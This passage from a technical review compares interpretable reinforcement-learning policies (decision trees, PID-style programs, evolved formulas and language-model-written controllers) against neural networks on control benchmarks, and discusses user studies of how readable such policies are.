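The ICCT's 1,281 is 33% above the three networks' average of 966, 27% above the large network and 3% above the medium one. The standard errors (the figures after ±) are very large for the small and large networks, which suggests that some of their five training runs went badly. Anyone choosing a network to deploy would discard the bad runs, so 3% is the fairer estimate. That still favours the ICCT, which has less than a tenth of the medium network's parameters.

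None of the six tasks involves a legged robot, and none requires more than two numbers per action, compared with six for HalfCheetah. Paleja and colleagues prove that an ICCT can approximate any continuous policy, including one for a legged robot, to any desired accuracy, but the proof does not limit the number of leaves. As calculated earlier, copying a smooth rule with constant leaves can require an enormous number of them. The closest evidence for legged robots comes from the distilled trees of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, which also have linear leaves and kept about four fifths of a network's return on HalfCheetah.

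### SYMPOL's trees of about 50 nodes

Marton and colleagues gave up the linear formulas as well. Their method, SYMPOL, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, trains axis-aligned trees with a fixed action in each leaf. Training starts from a complete seven-level tree with 127 tests and 128 leaves. Each test stores a weight and a separate threshold for every state variable, and uses the variable with the largest weight. The straight-through trick supplies the gradients for PPO.

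Training a tree this way is unstable because a change to the top test can send most states down different paths, where the lower tests no longer suit them. SYMPOL therefore gathers more experience before each update as training goes on, ending at 128 times the initial amount. It also keeps shrinking the weights that determine which variable each test uses, so that none grows too large for the test to switch to another variable. A neural network estimates future rewards during training but is not part of the finished policy.

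Many tests in the finished tree are redundant. If a state has already passed the test x ≤ 0.5, a later test of x ≤ 0.6 can have only one answer. Removing such tests leaves 50.5 nodes on average, or about 25 leaves.

Marton and colleagues compared these trees with hardened soft trees and with distilled trees of two sizes. In Acrobot, the controller has to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line, and it loses one point per step.

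| Task | SYMPOL | SYMPOL nodes | Hardened soft tree | Distilled, up to 32 leaves | Distilled, up to 256 leaves | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 39 | 128 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | 79 | −205 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain car (continuous push) | 94 | 23 | −10 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | 56 | −1,343 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar lander (four choices) | −57 | 55 | −221 | −197 | −150 | 241 |

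SYMPOL matches the network on cart-pole and nearly matches it on Acrobot and mountain car. On pendulum and the lander, it is the best of the trees but well behind the network. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that axis-aligned trees may not be ideal for tasks governed by physics. The trees do better on grid puzzles, where each test checks whether a particular object is in a particular square.

The loss from conversion was measured with Cohen's d, which here is the model's average return during training minus the policy's average return after any distillation or hardening, divided by their typical spread. By convention, anything above 0.8 is a large effect. The average d was 3.4 for the smaller distilled trees, 2.5 for the larger ones and 3.1 for hardened soft trees, but only −0.02 for SYMPOL.

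SYMPOL's average is close to zero partly because gains and losses cancel. The trees scored worse in the final test than during training on the lander (0.37) and pendulum (0.47), and better on mountain car (−1.04). The trees did not change between the two measurements, so these differences are probably chance, including luck in picking the settings that looked best during training. Cohen's d also compares a policy only with an earlier version of itself, so it shows only a small loss for SYMPOL's lander, which crashed too often to be useful.

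### Refitting trees and searching for the best one

DTPO (decision tree policy optimization) does without the straight-through trick. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop that grows a new tree in every round:

1. Start with a single leaf that picks every action with equal probability.
2. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps.
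3. For each state it visited, use the policy gradient to calculate how the probability of each action should change.
4. Fit a new tree to the adjusted probabilities with the standard greedy method, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
5. Go back to step 2. Every ten rounds, make a copy that always takes its most likely action, and test it.

DTPO uses gradients to set target probabilities and CART-style fitting to find the tests, so it doesn't have to differentiate through the tree. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best of the tested copies. The experiments covered only tasks where the policy chooses actions from a list. The table compares trees of at most 16 leaves from DTPO and from VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a DQN. In the navigation task, the policy must cross a three-dimensional grid whose squares vary in danger.

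| Task | DTPO | VIPER | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 494 | 367 | 306 | 493 |
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole hanging down | 414 | 444 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum with two torques | −628 | −207 | −154 | −149 |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 49 | 0 | 0 | 53 |

VIPER trains its trees to copy a DQN, so its results depend on how well the DQN learns. DTPO did far better than VIPER on the navigation task, where the DQN learned nothing useful, but much worse on pendulum, where the DQN learned well. Neither method was consistently ahead across all 17 tasks, so direct training did not prove to be the general solution to information loss that its supporters had hoped for.

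Neither method can tell whether a better tree of the same size exists. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, had already built one that can, called OMDT, for tasks with a short list of states and known probabilities of moving between them. It turns the choice of tree into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For each state s and action a, let x(s,a) be the discounted number of times the policy takes a in s. The program maximises

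Σ x(s,a) × (average reward for taking a in s)

subject to two sets of conditions. The visits have to balance, so that for every state

Σ_a x(s,a) = (probability of starting in s) + γ × (discounted visits that lead into s).

The policy must also be a tree. Yes-or-no unknowns record which variable and threshold each test uses and which action each leaf holds, and x(s,a) must be zero unless the leaf that s reaches holds action a. A commercial solver searches for the best solution, producing better trees the longer it runs. If it finishes, it has proved that no tree of that size has a higher return. On a slippery grid of 16 squares, for example, it proved that no tree with two levels of tests has a discounted return above 0.37.

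Trees with seven tests came close to the best possible policy of any size on eight of the 13 tasks. Trees that VIPER fitted did significantly worse at small sizes. Vos and Verwer attribute this partly to teachers too complicated for a small tree to copy, and partly to the tree using some of its tests on states it will never visit. But the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and it needs a finite list of states, which robots with continuous states don't have.

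### Mazes always have a shallow optimal tree

Exact search settles one small task at a time, but Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) proved a result for a whole family of tasks in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*. Their mazes have d dimensions and k box-shaped obstacles, and the policy has to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, changing one coordinate by one unit at each step. They proved that every such maze has an optimal policy in the form of an oblique tree of depth O(log k + 2^d), which means the depth is at most a fixed multiple of log k + 2^d.

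Mansour and colleagues construct the tree in their proof. They extend every face of every obstacle across the whole maze, and do the same through the goal, which cuts the space into rectangular cells. Each cell is either free or completely covered by an obstacle, so the policy can cross a free cell in any direction without hitting anything. They then take a shortest path and, working backwards from the goal, reorder its moves so that it goes from cell corner to cell corner, which doesn't change its length. An optimal policy therefore only needs to identify the current cell and head for the correct corner.

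The tree finds the cell by binary search. With 100 obstacles in a flat maze, there are at most 201 lines in each direction, so locating a position takes at most eight tests per direction, or 16 in total. The total distance to the goal through each of the cell's four corners is the distance to that corner plus the known distance from there to the goal. The tree compares two corners, then compares the better one with the next, so it finds the best corner in three more tests. Each comparison is a single oblique test because, within a cell, the distance to a corner is a sum of coordinates with plus or minus signs. The policy needs about 19 tests for any decision.

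The 2^d term arises because a cell in d dimensions has up to 2^d corners, and comparing that many one after another takes 2^d − 1 tests per decision. That is three tests for a two-dimensional warehouse floor, seven for a three-dimensional maze, 1,023 in ten dimensions, and 131,071 in 17 dimensions, the number of HalfCheetah's state variables. The theorem therefore guarantees a shallow tree only when there are few dimensions. Mansour and colleagues do not prove that the 2^d term is necessary, so a better construction might avoid it.

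Depth also overstates how readable a tree is. The flat maze with 100 obstacles can have about 40,000 cells, and the construction gives each free cell at least one leaf of its own. A person could follow any one decision through 19 tests but could not read the whole tree. Mazes are also simpler than machines because they don't involve momentum. An agent in a maze can turn as soon as it reaches a corner, whereas a robot has to slow down first.

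The theorem disproves the general claim that an optimal policy must be harder to follow than a tree. But Mansour and colleagues caution that for Go, chess and Atari games, people know good opaque policies and no good interpretable ones, though this may only mean that nobody has found one yet.

### Learning a tree with part of the state hidden

Learning a decision tree from reward can fail even when a good, tiny tree exists. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) studied a method that Nicholay Topin and colleagues introduced in 2021, which lets the learner decide the tree's shape as well as its contents. The learner sees only a range for each state variable, not its exact value. At each turn it can either act or run a test such as "is x at most 1?", which narrows the range and earns a small reward or penalty ζ.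 After every action, the ranges return to their full width. The tests it runs before acting form one path of a tree, and the action is the leaf.

The true state must be hidden from the learner, which otherwise would not need to ask questions. The task is therefore partially observable, and the learner has to solve it without memory because a tree's action can depend only on the answers to the current questions. Earlier work had shown that such problems are hard in several ways. Even when all the rules of the task are known, finding the best memoryless policy without randomness is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. A randomized policy can sometimes outperform every tree. The policy that is best overall can also be worse than another from a particular state, which causes problems for algorithms that estimate the value of each situation separately.

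Kohler and colleagues tested this on a grid with only four squares and the goal at the bottom right. One test is enough for an optimal tree:

```
Is x at most 1 (the left column)?
   yes: move right
   no:  move down
```

They trained six algorithms at 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, with 100 runs for each value. The one-test tree is optimal throughout that range, but the algorithms most often learned a single leaf that always makes the same move. In a second experiment, they fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried a wide range of settings, with a million training steps per run. Q-learning found the optimal tree 3% of the time, whereas it found an optimal policy 50% of the time on the same grid with the state visible. Versions of the algorithms that could see the true state only during training did somewhat better.

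Both the 3% and the 50% are averages over many settings, some of them surely poor, so poor settings alone probably don't explain the gap. A further test supports the view that the hidden state causes the failures. When Kohler and colleagues changed the task so that actions no longer affected the next state, making it an ordinary classification problem, the difficulty of the hidden state disappeared and the algorithms consistently found the best tree.

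The paper's title is broader than this evidence. SYMPOL, ICCT and soft trees fix the shape of the tree in advance and learn from the full state, so the experiments don't apply to them directly. Kohler and colleagues recommend fixed-shape trees or imitation for future work. With a fixed shape, though, someone has to guess the right size before training starts.

### Bad trees and bad searches

A trained tree may score badly because no good tree of that size exists or because the training method failed to find one. A good tree of that size found by any method rules out the first explanation, so results from competing methods can be combined.

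The clearest case is Pendulum, where SYMPOL's trees had about 28 leaves and averaged −323, while the network averaged −191. VIPER's trees for the two-torque version had at most 16 leaves and averaged −207. A leaf in the continuous version can hold either of those two torques, so those trees also work there. Trees smaller than SYMPOL's can therefore come close to the network's score, and most of SYMPOL's shortfall probably comes from its search failing to find better trees. By the same reasoning, the distilled trees that scored −854 and −1,251 must have been poor copies.

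The lander results support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Trees with 32 constant leaves scored 192 when Paleja and colleagues trained them directly, 185 when they used DAgger, and 206 after the pruning by Ringer and Tokic. SYMPOL's −57 and Silva's −88 came from trees with the same kind of tests and leaves. But all three good scores are for the version with two throttles, where a leaf can fire the main and side engines together or at part power. The version with four choices allows neither, so it may need a larger tree.

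Proof that no good small tree exists is much rarer. OMDT can provide it for tasks with a short list of states. This partly meets Rudin and colleagues' 2021 request for a way to tell whether the search or the form of model is at fault. Nobody has such a test for legged robots. Silva, Paleja, Marton, Vos and their colleagues all left those robots out of their experiments, and exact search can't handle continuous states. Ringer and Tokic's distilled tree for HalfCheetah lost almost half of its teacher's return, but it remains unclear whether that is close to the best a tree of that size can do or whether copying a network failed to find a much faster one.

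## Policies written as formulas and programs, 2018 to 2026

The trees and linear policies described so far use only the current state. A program can also use readings from earlier steps, and engineers have relied on controllers that do so for decades. The most common is the PID controller, which holds a measurement at a target by adding three weighted terms. The proportional term is the current error (the target minus the measurement), the integral term is the sum of past errors, and the derivative term depends on how fast the measurement is changing. Engineers usually tune the weights by trial.

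Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, had a computer tune the weights and work out when to switch from one PID controller to another. They defined a small programming language with arithmetic, current and past sensor readings, sums over recent readings, and if-then-else. The language allows far too many programs to search, so a person also supplies a "sketch", which limits the search to one family. For the car-racing simulator TORCS, the sketch allowed PID controllers joined by tests on weighted sums of sensor readings. The search has five steps:

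1. Train a neural network to drive, and record its sensor readings and actions over a lap.
2. List short programs that fit the sketch and tune their constants to imitate the network. Start from the one that earns the most reward on the track.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, look up what the network would have done at each point, and add this to the records.
4. List programs with a similar structure, tune their constants, and keep the one closest to the network.
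5. Go back to step 3 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 is the same remedy that DAgger applies to trees. Without this step, or without the sketch, the search found no program within its twelve-hour limit that could finish a race. Without the network, it found a program that took more than twice as long per lap on the easier of two tracks, and found none for the harder one.

### Reading a racing program

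This is the acceleration program for the harder track, Aalborg, rewritten in words:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:  target = 0.44
otherwise:                                      target = 0.40

acceleration =   3.97 × (target − engine speed)
              +  0.01 × (sum of the last five such errors)
              + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)
```

A second PID formula steers the car towards the centre line. The car has 29 sensors, and the two formulas use only engine speed and the distance from the centre line.

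When the car is off the centre line and its engine speed is steady at 0.35, the first term is 0.20 and the others are close to zero, so the car accelerates gently. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.34 to 0.35, the last term is −0.49, which brings the total to −0.29, and the car stops accelerating. The program therefore mostly keeps the engine speed steady. Neither reading shows a bend ahead, so the program has to hold a speed that is safe for the sharpest bend.

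The if-test has little effect. The edges of the track are at −1 and 1, so the test picks out a strip one thousandth of the track's width. When Verma and colleagues removed such tests from the sketch, lap times rose by six seconds on Aalborg and hardly changed on the easier track.

The program was slower than the network on both training tracks, by 13% on the easier one (62 seconds against 54) and by 45% on Aalborg (2:39 against 1:50). But it steered much more smoothly and coped better with faulty sensors. When the engine-speed and position readings dropped out half the time on the easier track, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network.

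Verma and colleagues also proved facts about the program, for example that if the engine speed barely changes over six readings, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 at the next step. They knew of no software that could verify their network of three layers of 600 units in a reasonable time.

The same method produced tiny programs for classic tasks. On mountain car, a program with two tests scored −108, just above the −110 needed to count as solved, while the network scored −85. As printed, the program pushes left when the car is rolling right faster than 0.0035, and otherwise pushes right. That would brake the car and leave it in the valley, so the paper presumably swaps the two actions by mistake, an error that would be very hard to spot in a table of network weights.

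### The dispute over unseen tracks

Verma and colleagues also tried each policy on two tracks it had not trained on. The programs finished all four of these tests, and the networks crashed in all four. Later work often cited results like these as evidence that programs generalise better than networks.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly. The reward at each moment was

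speed × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|),

where θ is the angle between the car and the track, d is the distance from the centre line, and β was 1. They trained new networks with β = 0.5. For a car pointing straight ahead at d = 0.6, the bracket is 0.4 under the original reward, so driving faster earns more. With β = 0.5 it is −0.1, so driving faster loses points. The new reward therefore favours slowing down whenever the car is badly placed.

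The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The brackets show how many of the cautious networks that had learned their training track also finished the new one.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG track 2 | 1:41 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:52 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 |
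| Alpine 2 | 3:17 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:20 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

So networks can generalise to these tracks, and those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program everywhere. But only 13 of 30 networks learned the speedway, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. A developer can discard a network that fails on its training track, but can't run the same check on a track nobody has driven yet. About a quarter of the successful speedway networks crashed on one new track and about a third on the other, while the program finished all three of its runs. Three runs are too few to show that the program is more reliable, since a policy that fails a quarter of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

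Networks also did better with fewer inputs. In Karel, a set of puzzles on a grid, earlier networks had failed when the grid grew to 100 by 100 squares. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only the neighbouring squares and its own last action, and it solved four of the five puzzles at that size, while the programs solved two. A program that ignores 27 of 29 sensors is protected against misleading inputs in the same way, but a designer can also protect a network by restricting its inputs.

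In a parking task, a car has to get out of a space, and the test spaces are tighter than the training ones. The programs succeeded 26% of the time in training and 16% in the test, compared with 86% and 18% for the networks. The programs generalise far better if measured by the drop in success rate, but the two test scores are about equal. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, but none of the 15 networks did.

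Rajabpour and colleagues want benchmarks that require something that is hard for networks to learn, such as keeping a list of places still to visit. They built a large maze with few walls and had a language model write programs for it. The model produced breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works on a maze of any size, while their network failed even on the small training mazes. But the algorithm assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares, so a robot could not run it as written. These experiments do not show that programs generalise better than networks when the task is to set six torques.

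### Evolved formulas

Genetic programming does not need a teacher or a sketch. It starts with random formulas, scores each one in the simulator, and fills the next generation with altered or recombined copies of the best. Cartesian genetic programming stores a policy as a network of operations, and linear genetic programming stores it as a list of instructions. Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024) tested both on eight continuous robot tasks in *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*. They describe the results as competitive with standard reinforcement learning and the evolved graphs as small.

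Vincze and colleagues read the returns for six robots off the published charts, so the figures are approximate. The last column compares the better version with the large SAC network from the SMOSE experiments.

| Robot | Cartesian | Linear | Share of SAC network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 1,090 | 1,080 | 25% |
| Hopper | 1,150 | 1,120 | 44% |
| Ant | 1,130 | 1,210 | 23% |
| HalfCheetah | 6,375 | 6,389 | 54% |
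| Reacher | −68.5 | −58.5 | – |
| Swimmer | 280 | 279 | 408% |

"Competitive" overstates most of these results. Walker2d, Hopper and Ant earn a point for every step they stay up, so a robot that stood still for a whole run would collect about 1,000. Returns of 1,080 to 1,210 are consistent with robots that kept their balance but barely moved. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no such bonus, so the formulas must have made those two robots move.

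A short formula can also be hard to understand. Mathurin Videau and colleagues evolved this one for a hopping robot in *Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and Wilson (2023), in *Evolutionary Methods for Interpretable Control*, prints it in full. Here s1, s3 and so on are state variables:

```
torque 1 = sin(exp(s8))
torque 2 = −6.26 × (s7 + sin(s3 + s7))
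torque 3 = sin(sin(s7) − sin(s8) − s10 × (s1 − log(|s8 × s3| + 0.0001) − 5.86))
```

The formula contains only three constants and five state variables, but it is hard to think of a physical reason for the leg torque to vary as it does. As s8 rises from 0 to 1 to 1.5, the first torque goes from 0.84 to 0.41 to −0.97, and it oscillates faster and faster as s8 rises further.

Formulas have an advantage that trees lack. Marchetti et al. (2024) point out in *Automatic design of interpretable control laws through parametrized genetic programming* that when the machine is linear, an engineer can combine its equations with the control formula and analyse whether the whole system is stable.

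Gradients can also guide the search for formulas. Wilson describes a 2021 method by Mikel Landajuela and colleagues in which a neural network generates candidate formulas and is trained on the rewards they receive. The gradients adjust the network, so the method works even though a formula's structure can't change smoothly. A trained policy, called the "anchor", guides the process. The resulting formulas did better than formulas fitted to imitate an expert, which can drift away from the expert's behavior over a full run.

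Other researchers evolve several short programs and a structure that switches between them, much as SMOSE switches between linear experts. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (2026) reports that this approach did no better on the MuJoCo robots than MAPLE, which is smaller and simpler. The switching approach is meant mainly for learning several tasks at once, which the standard robots don't require.

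### Swimmer and the weak baseline

On Swimmer, evolved formulas scored about 280, while the SAC and PPO networks in the SMOSE experiments all scored under 100. The gap appears to favor formulas, but these scores alone don't establish that formulas suit a swimming robot better than neural networks.

Other networks score far higher. For example, Cichocki distilled a tree from a TD3 network that scored 354. The evolved formulas score only about four fifths of that, which is also less than the 2018 linear policy and Cichocki's 12-leaf tree.

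The low SAC and PPO scores therefore result from how those networks were trained, as did PPO's low score on HalfCheetah, so beating them is weak evidence about what a network can do. SAC and PPO discount later rewards, while evolution and random search count them in full, which may partly explain the low scores. The Swimmer results still support Rudin's position because trees and linear policies match the strong networks there, not because formulas beat the weak ones.

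### Language models as programmers

Random changes to a program usually break it. From 2025, several groups instead used a language model, whose training already covers a good deal about code and control, to write the new programs. The model receives a description of the task and one or two earlier programs, and writes a new one. A simulator scores it, and the best programs go into the next request. Researchers don't have to design a special language or a program sketch.

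Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, added images to the feedback the language model receives. Their method, MLES, shows the model what a program did, such as the path of a falling lander, and asks it to diagnose the failure before revising the code. The search made 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and kept a pool of the 16 best programs. The requests for the car-racing task cost about 42 cents.

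They tested MLES on the four-choice lunar lander and on Car Racing, where the policy sees a top-down image and sets steering, throttle and brake. The lander score combines return, fuel use and the share of safe landings, and a score above 1 means every landing succeeded. The car score is the percentage of the track covered.

| Policy | Lander, training cases | Lander, new cases | Car, training tracks | Car, new tracks |
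|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Same search without pictures | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| PPO network | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| DQN network | 1.02 | 0.51 | 79.8 | 71.7 |

On new cases, MLES and PPO perform about equally on both tasks. The comparison slightly favours MLES because it selected programs by the scores in the table, while the PPO networks trained on the tasks' standard rewards. The car score also does not measure speed. Still, each MLES program fits on a page, while the PPO networks had about 270,000 parameters for the lander and 4.5 million for the car.

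The programs generalised no better than PPO in these tests. On the lander, MLES lost more of its score on new cases than PPO did. Combining all 16 final programs by vote raised the lander score on new cases to 0.90, above PPO, but anyone who wants to understand the combined policy has to read all 16.

This is the core of the best lander program:

```
target tilt   = 0.5 × position + 0.5 × horizontal velocity
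target height = 0.3 × |position| + 0.7 × (vertical velocity)²
turn = 1.6 × (target tilt − tilt) − 1.2 × angular velocity
lift = 1.3 × (target height − height) − 0.4 × vertical velocity
```

The main engine fires if lift is above 0.10 and larger than the absolute value of turn. Otherwise, a side engine fires if turn is above 0.15 or below -0.15. Most of this structure was already in the human-written starting program, and the search mainly changed its constants. The search also added the squared velocity, which makes physical sense because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A lander falling twice as fast has to start braking from much higher up.

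The model's comments are less reliable than its code. In the lander program, the comment beside one rule refers to the right engine, but the rule fires the left one. In the car program, a comment describes a gradual increase in throttle on straights, but the program resets the throttle to zero at every step before adding 0.05, so it stays at 0.05 once the car is moving. In a moderately sharp bend, the throttle can reach almost 0.5, although the comment there describes this as a reduction. The car still covers the track. Readers who rely on the comments will misunderstand the policy unless they also work through the code.

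Car Racing is also one of the few tasks in which a readable policy works from images. The program finds the road by selecting grey pixels and steers towards their average position. This works in the simulator because every road is the same grey, but it would not work well with a camera on a real street.

Results depend heavily on the language model. Without a starting program, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 on the lander's training cases, while the newer GPT-5-mini scored 1.01. On Car Racing, GPT-5-mini covered every training track completely and needed 209 requests to match what GPT-4o-mini achieved in 2,000.

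Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, used GPT-4o on the same version of the lander and reported ordinary returns. After about 200 requests, the search produced a 59-line program that returned 144 on average, below the 200-point threshold, while a PPO network with about 10,000 parameters returned 214. The program landed successfully in seven of its ten test runs and the network in six of ten, a difference too small to show that the program is more reliable.

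The published excerpt fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0 at high altitude, 0.5 at middle altitude and 0.2 near the ground. These thresholds approximate the squared-velocity rule in steps, and the excerpt amounts to an axis-aligned tree. SYMPOL's trees averaged −57 on the four-choice lander, 200 points below the program's score. That score is for the single best program rather than an average, but the gap suggests that much better trees exist than the ones SYMPOL found.

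### Tuning the constants separately

Language models are better at choosing the structure of a program than at choosing exact numbers for it, such as a weight of 11.4. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the two tasks. A small open model (Qwen 2.5 Coder, with 7 billion parameters) writes the program, and software replaces every number in it with an adjustable constant. An optimiser then changes the constants at random 100 times, keeping each change that raises the score, before the program is compared with the others.

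They tried this on five simulated tasks, one of which was making the Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, walk backwards. Each task lasts 1,000 steps, and a policy can earn at most one point per step.

| Task | Model alone | With tuned constants |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah | 159 | 252 |
| Quadruped | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 | 34 | 153 |

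Tuning helped most on the robots with the most joints. All five programs are under 35 lines, and all but the quadruped's have fewer than ten constants. Bosio and colleagues did not run a neural network for comparison, but the speeds are modest. The cheetah, a close relative of HalfCheetah, ran at 2.5 metres per second, while the best linear policy for HalfCheetah reached about 6.7, though in a different set-up.

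The cheetah program turns out to be a linear policy too, with five weights:

```
joint 1 = −12.2 × input 4
joint 2 =  −0.6 × input 7
joint 3 =  11.4 × input 8
joint 4 =  −8.1 × input 9
joint 5 = −12.3 × input 8
joint 6 =   0
```

In the original code, input 4 is named "vel" and inputs 7 to 9 are named "ang_vel". But according to the program's first line, the first eight inputs are positions, so only input 9 is a velocity. The ball-in-cup program checks whether an absolute value is greater than −12.071, which is always true. Deleting that test and a similar one would leave two simple formulas. These programs need cleaning up, but they are short enough for an engineer to do it in minutes.

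*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) divides the work in the same way for factory scheduling and reports better schedules than neural networks produce, but its policy only chooses among five existing rules.

### Harder robots in late 2026

The most ambitious results for controllers written as code come from *Code to Control* (2026), which covers ten MuJoCo tasks. On nine of the tasks, its controllers, which combine code with tunable constants, beat two rival methods that use programs to plan ahead. On HumanoidStandup, where a human-shaped robot must stand up from the floor, the controller achieved a return of 127,370, about 4.3 times that of either rival.

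Those rivals are weak networks. On Swimmer, the new controller returned 321 and the neural-network baseline, CQL, returned 28, which makes CQL an even weaker baseline than SAC and PPO were in the earlier comparison. A planner with access to the real simulator is a better yardstick, and it returned 318. The new controller matches that and beats the evolved formulas' 280, but falls short of the TD3 network's 354 and the linear policy's 361.

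## How researchers measured whether a policy is readable

Returns on the same task are easy to compare, but researchers have no agreed unit for readability. They have called both eight-leaf trees and sets of linear formulas with 1,872 parameters "interpretable". The size limit they choose affects whether they conclude that readable policies can match black-box ones. For example, the 1,024-leaf tree for HalfCheetah clears the registered threshold, but this supports the case for readable policies only if a person can read a tree of that size.

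### Working out one action and reading the whole policy

Many of these papers take their standard from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which calls a model simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind at once. In practice, this means the person can use the inputs and the model's parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton noted that this gives two standards for decision trees, one for reading the whole tree and one for working out a single prediction. A prediction uses only one path from the top of the tree to a leaf, so working it out can be quick even if the whole tree is far too long to read.

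Lipton argued that trees, rule lists and linear models are not interpretable by nature, and suggested that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. For the HalfCheetah robot, for example, a network with two hidden layers of 16 units has 662 numbers. A tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 thresholds and 6,144 torques, so reading the whole policy means reading more than ten times as many numbers. However, working out a single action takes about ten comparisons with the tree, if it is well balanced, and 624 multiplications with the network.

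Later papers sometimes cite Lipton for the opposite view. Ringer and Tokic, who produced the 1,024-leaf trees, write that human-subject studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. They cite two papers for this, and one is Lipton's, which is a conceptual argument and includes no human-subject studies.

Lipton left "reasonable time" to the reader's judgement, but thought human limits would keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. Eight leaves and 1,872 parameters differ by a little over two orders of magnitude, so people could accept Lipton's definition and still disagree about whether each policy in between is readable.

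The definition also fits prediction better than control, and Lipton mostly set reinforcement learning aside. Working out one HalfCheetah action explains only a twentieth of a second of the robot's movement. Working out a whole run with the 1,024-leaf tree would take about 10,000 comparisons, and the reader would also have to calculate how the robot moves after each action.

### What people did in the user studies

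Silva and colleagues gave 15 people an online questionnaire about three cart-pole policies: a hardened tree, a rule list and a neural network. For each policy, participants traced five states through it to predict the action in each. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, statements about how easy the policy was to follow. They rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. Silva and colleagues do not report how many predictions were correct.

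The network was unusual for a black box because it had no hidden layer and no activation functions (the steps that let a network do more than add up weighted inputs), which made it a linear policy. Silva and colleagues simplified it further for the questionnaire by reducing each weight to one of two values. When they showed participants the full version afterwards, participants consistently said they would have given up on it. The study suggests that people prefer a small tree to weighted sums drawn as a network. This counts against the readability of linear policies, especially in tasks with more state variables, since cart-pole has only four and HalfCheetah has 17.

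The tree's size is less clear. An appendix lists two-leaf trees as the best for cart-pole, but a caption mentions two redundant tests in the full tree, which would then need at least four leaves. No tree in the experiments had more than 32 leaves.

Paleja and colleagues ran a larger study of their ICCTs (trees with short linear formulas at the leaves), with 34 participants. Each participant worked with an ICCT drawn as a tree, an ICCT written as a paragraph of rules, and a neural network. The policies drove a car either on the multi-lane ring road or on a simulated stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan. Participants gave six answers per policy, calculating acceleration and lane change for each of three sets of inputs.

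On the interstate, participants got significantly more answers right with the tree than with the network. They also took less time and rated the tree as more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire. Results on the ring road were similar. Participants did about as well with the paragraph as with the tree, so the advantage over the network doesn't seem to depend on the drawing. Each participant saw only one of the two roads, so each main comparison involves fewer than 34 people.

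Participants were fastest and most accurate on the first set of inputs, though Paleja and colleagues had expected them to improve with practice. Participants may have become tired, or the later sets may have been harder because more cars were on the road. A picture of the traffic didn't significantly help either.

The study doesn't state the size of the policies it showed participants. The ICCTs that Paleja and colleagues trained for the interstate had two to eight leaves and 15 to 69 parameters, and the networks had 46, 862 or 71,426 parameters. Participants presumably saw the smallest network, since nobody could work through 71,426 parameters in a survey. If so, the tree was easier to follow than a network of roughly the same size, which is a stronger result than if the network had been much larger. The ring-road trees in the main experiments had 16 leaves.

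Qian and colleagues designed a study with 50 participants and a single decision tree for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Participants traced through the tree to find its action in four trials and then rated their trust in it. In a worked example from the paper, feature 13 is 6.81, above 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, below 1.97, so the reader goes left. Feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the reader goes left and arrives at action 7.

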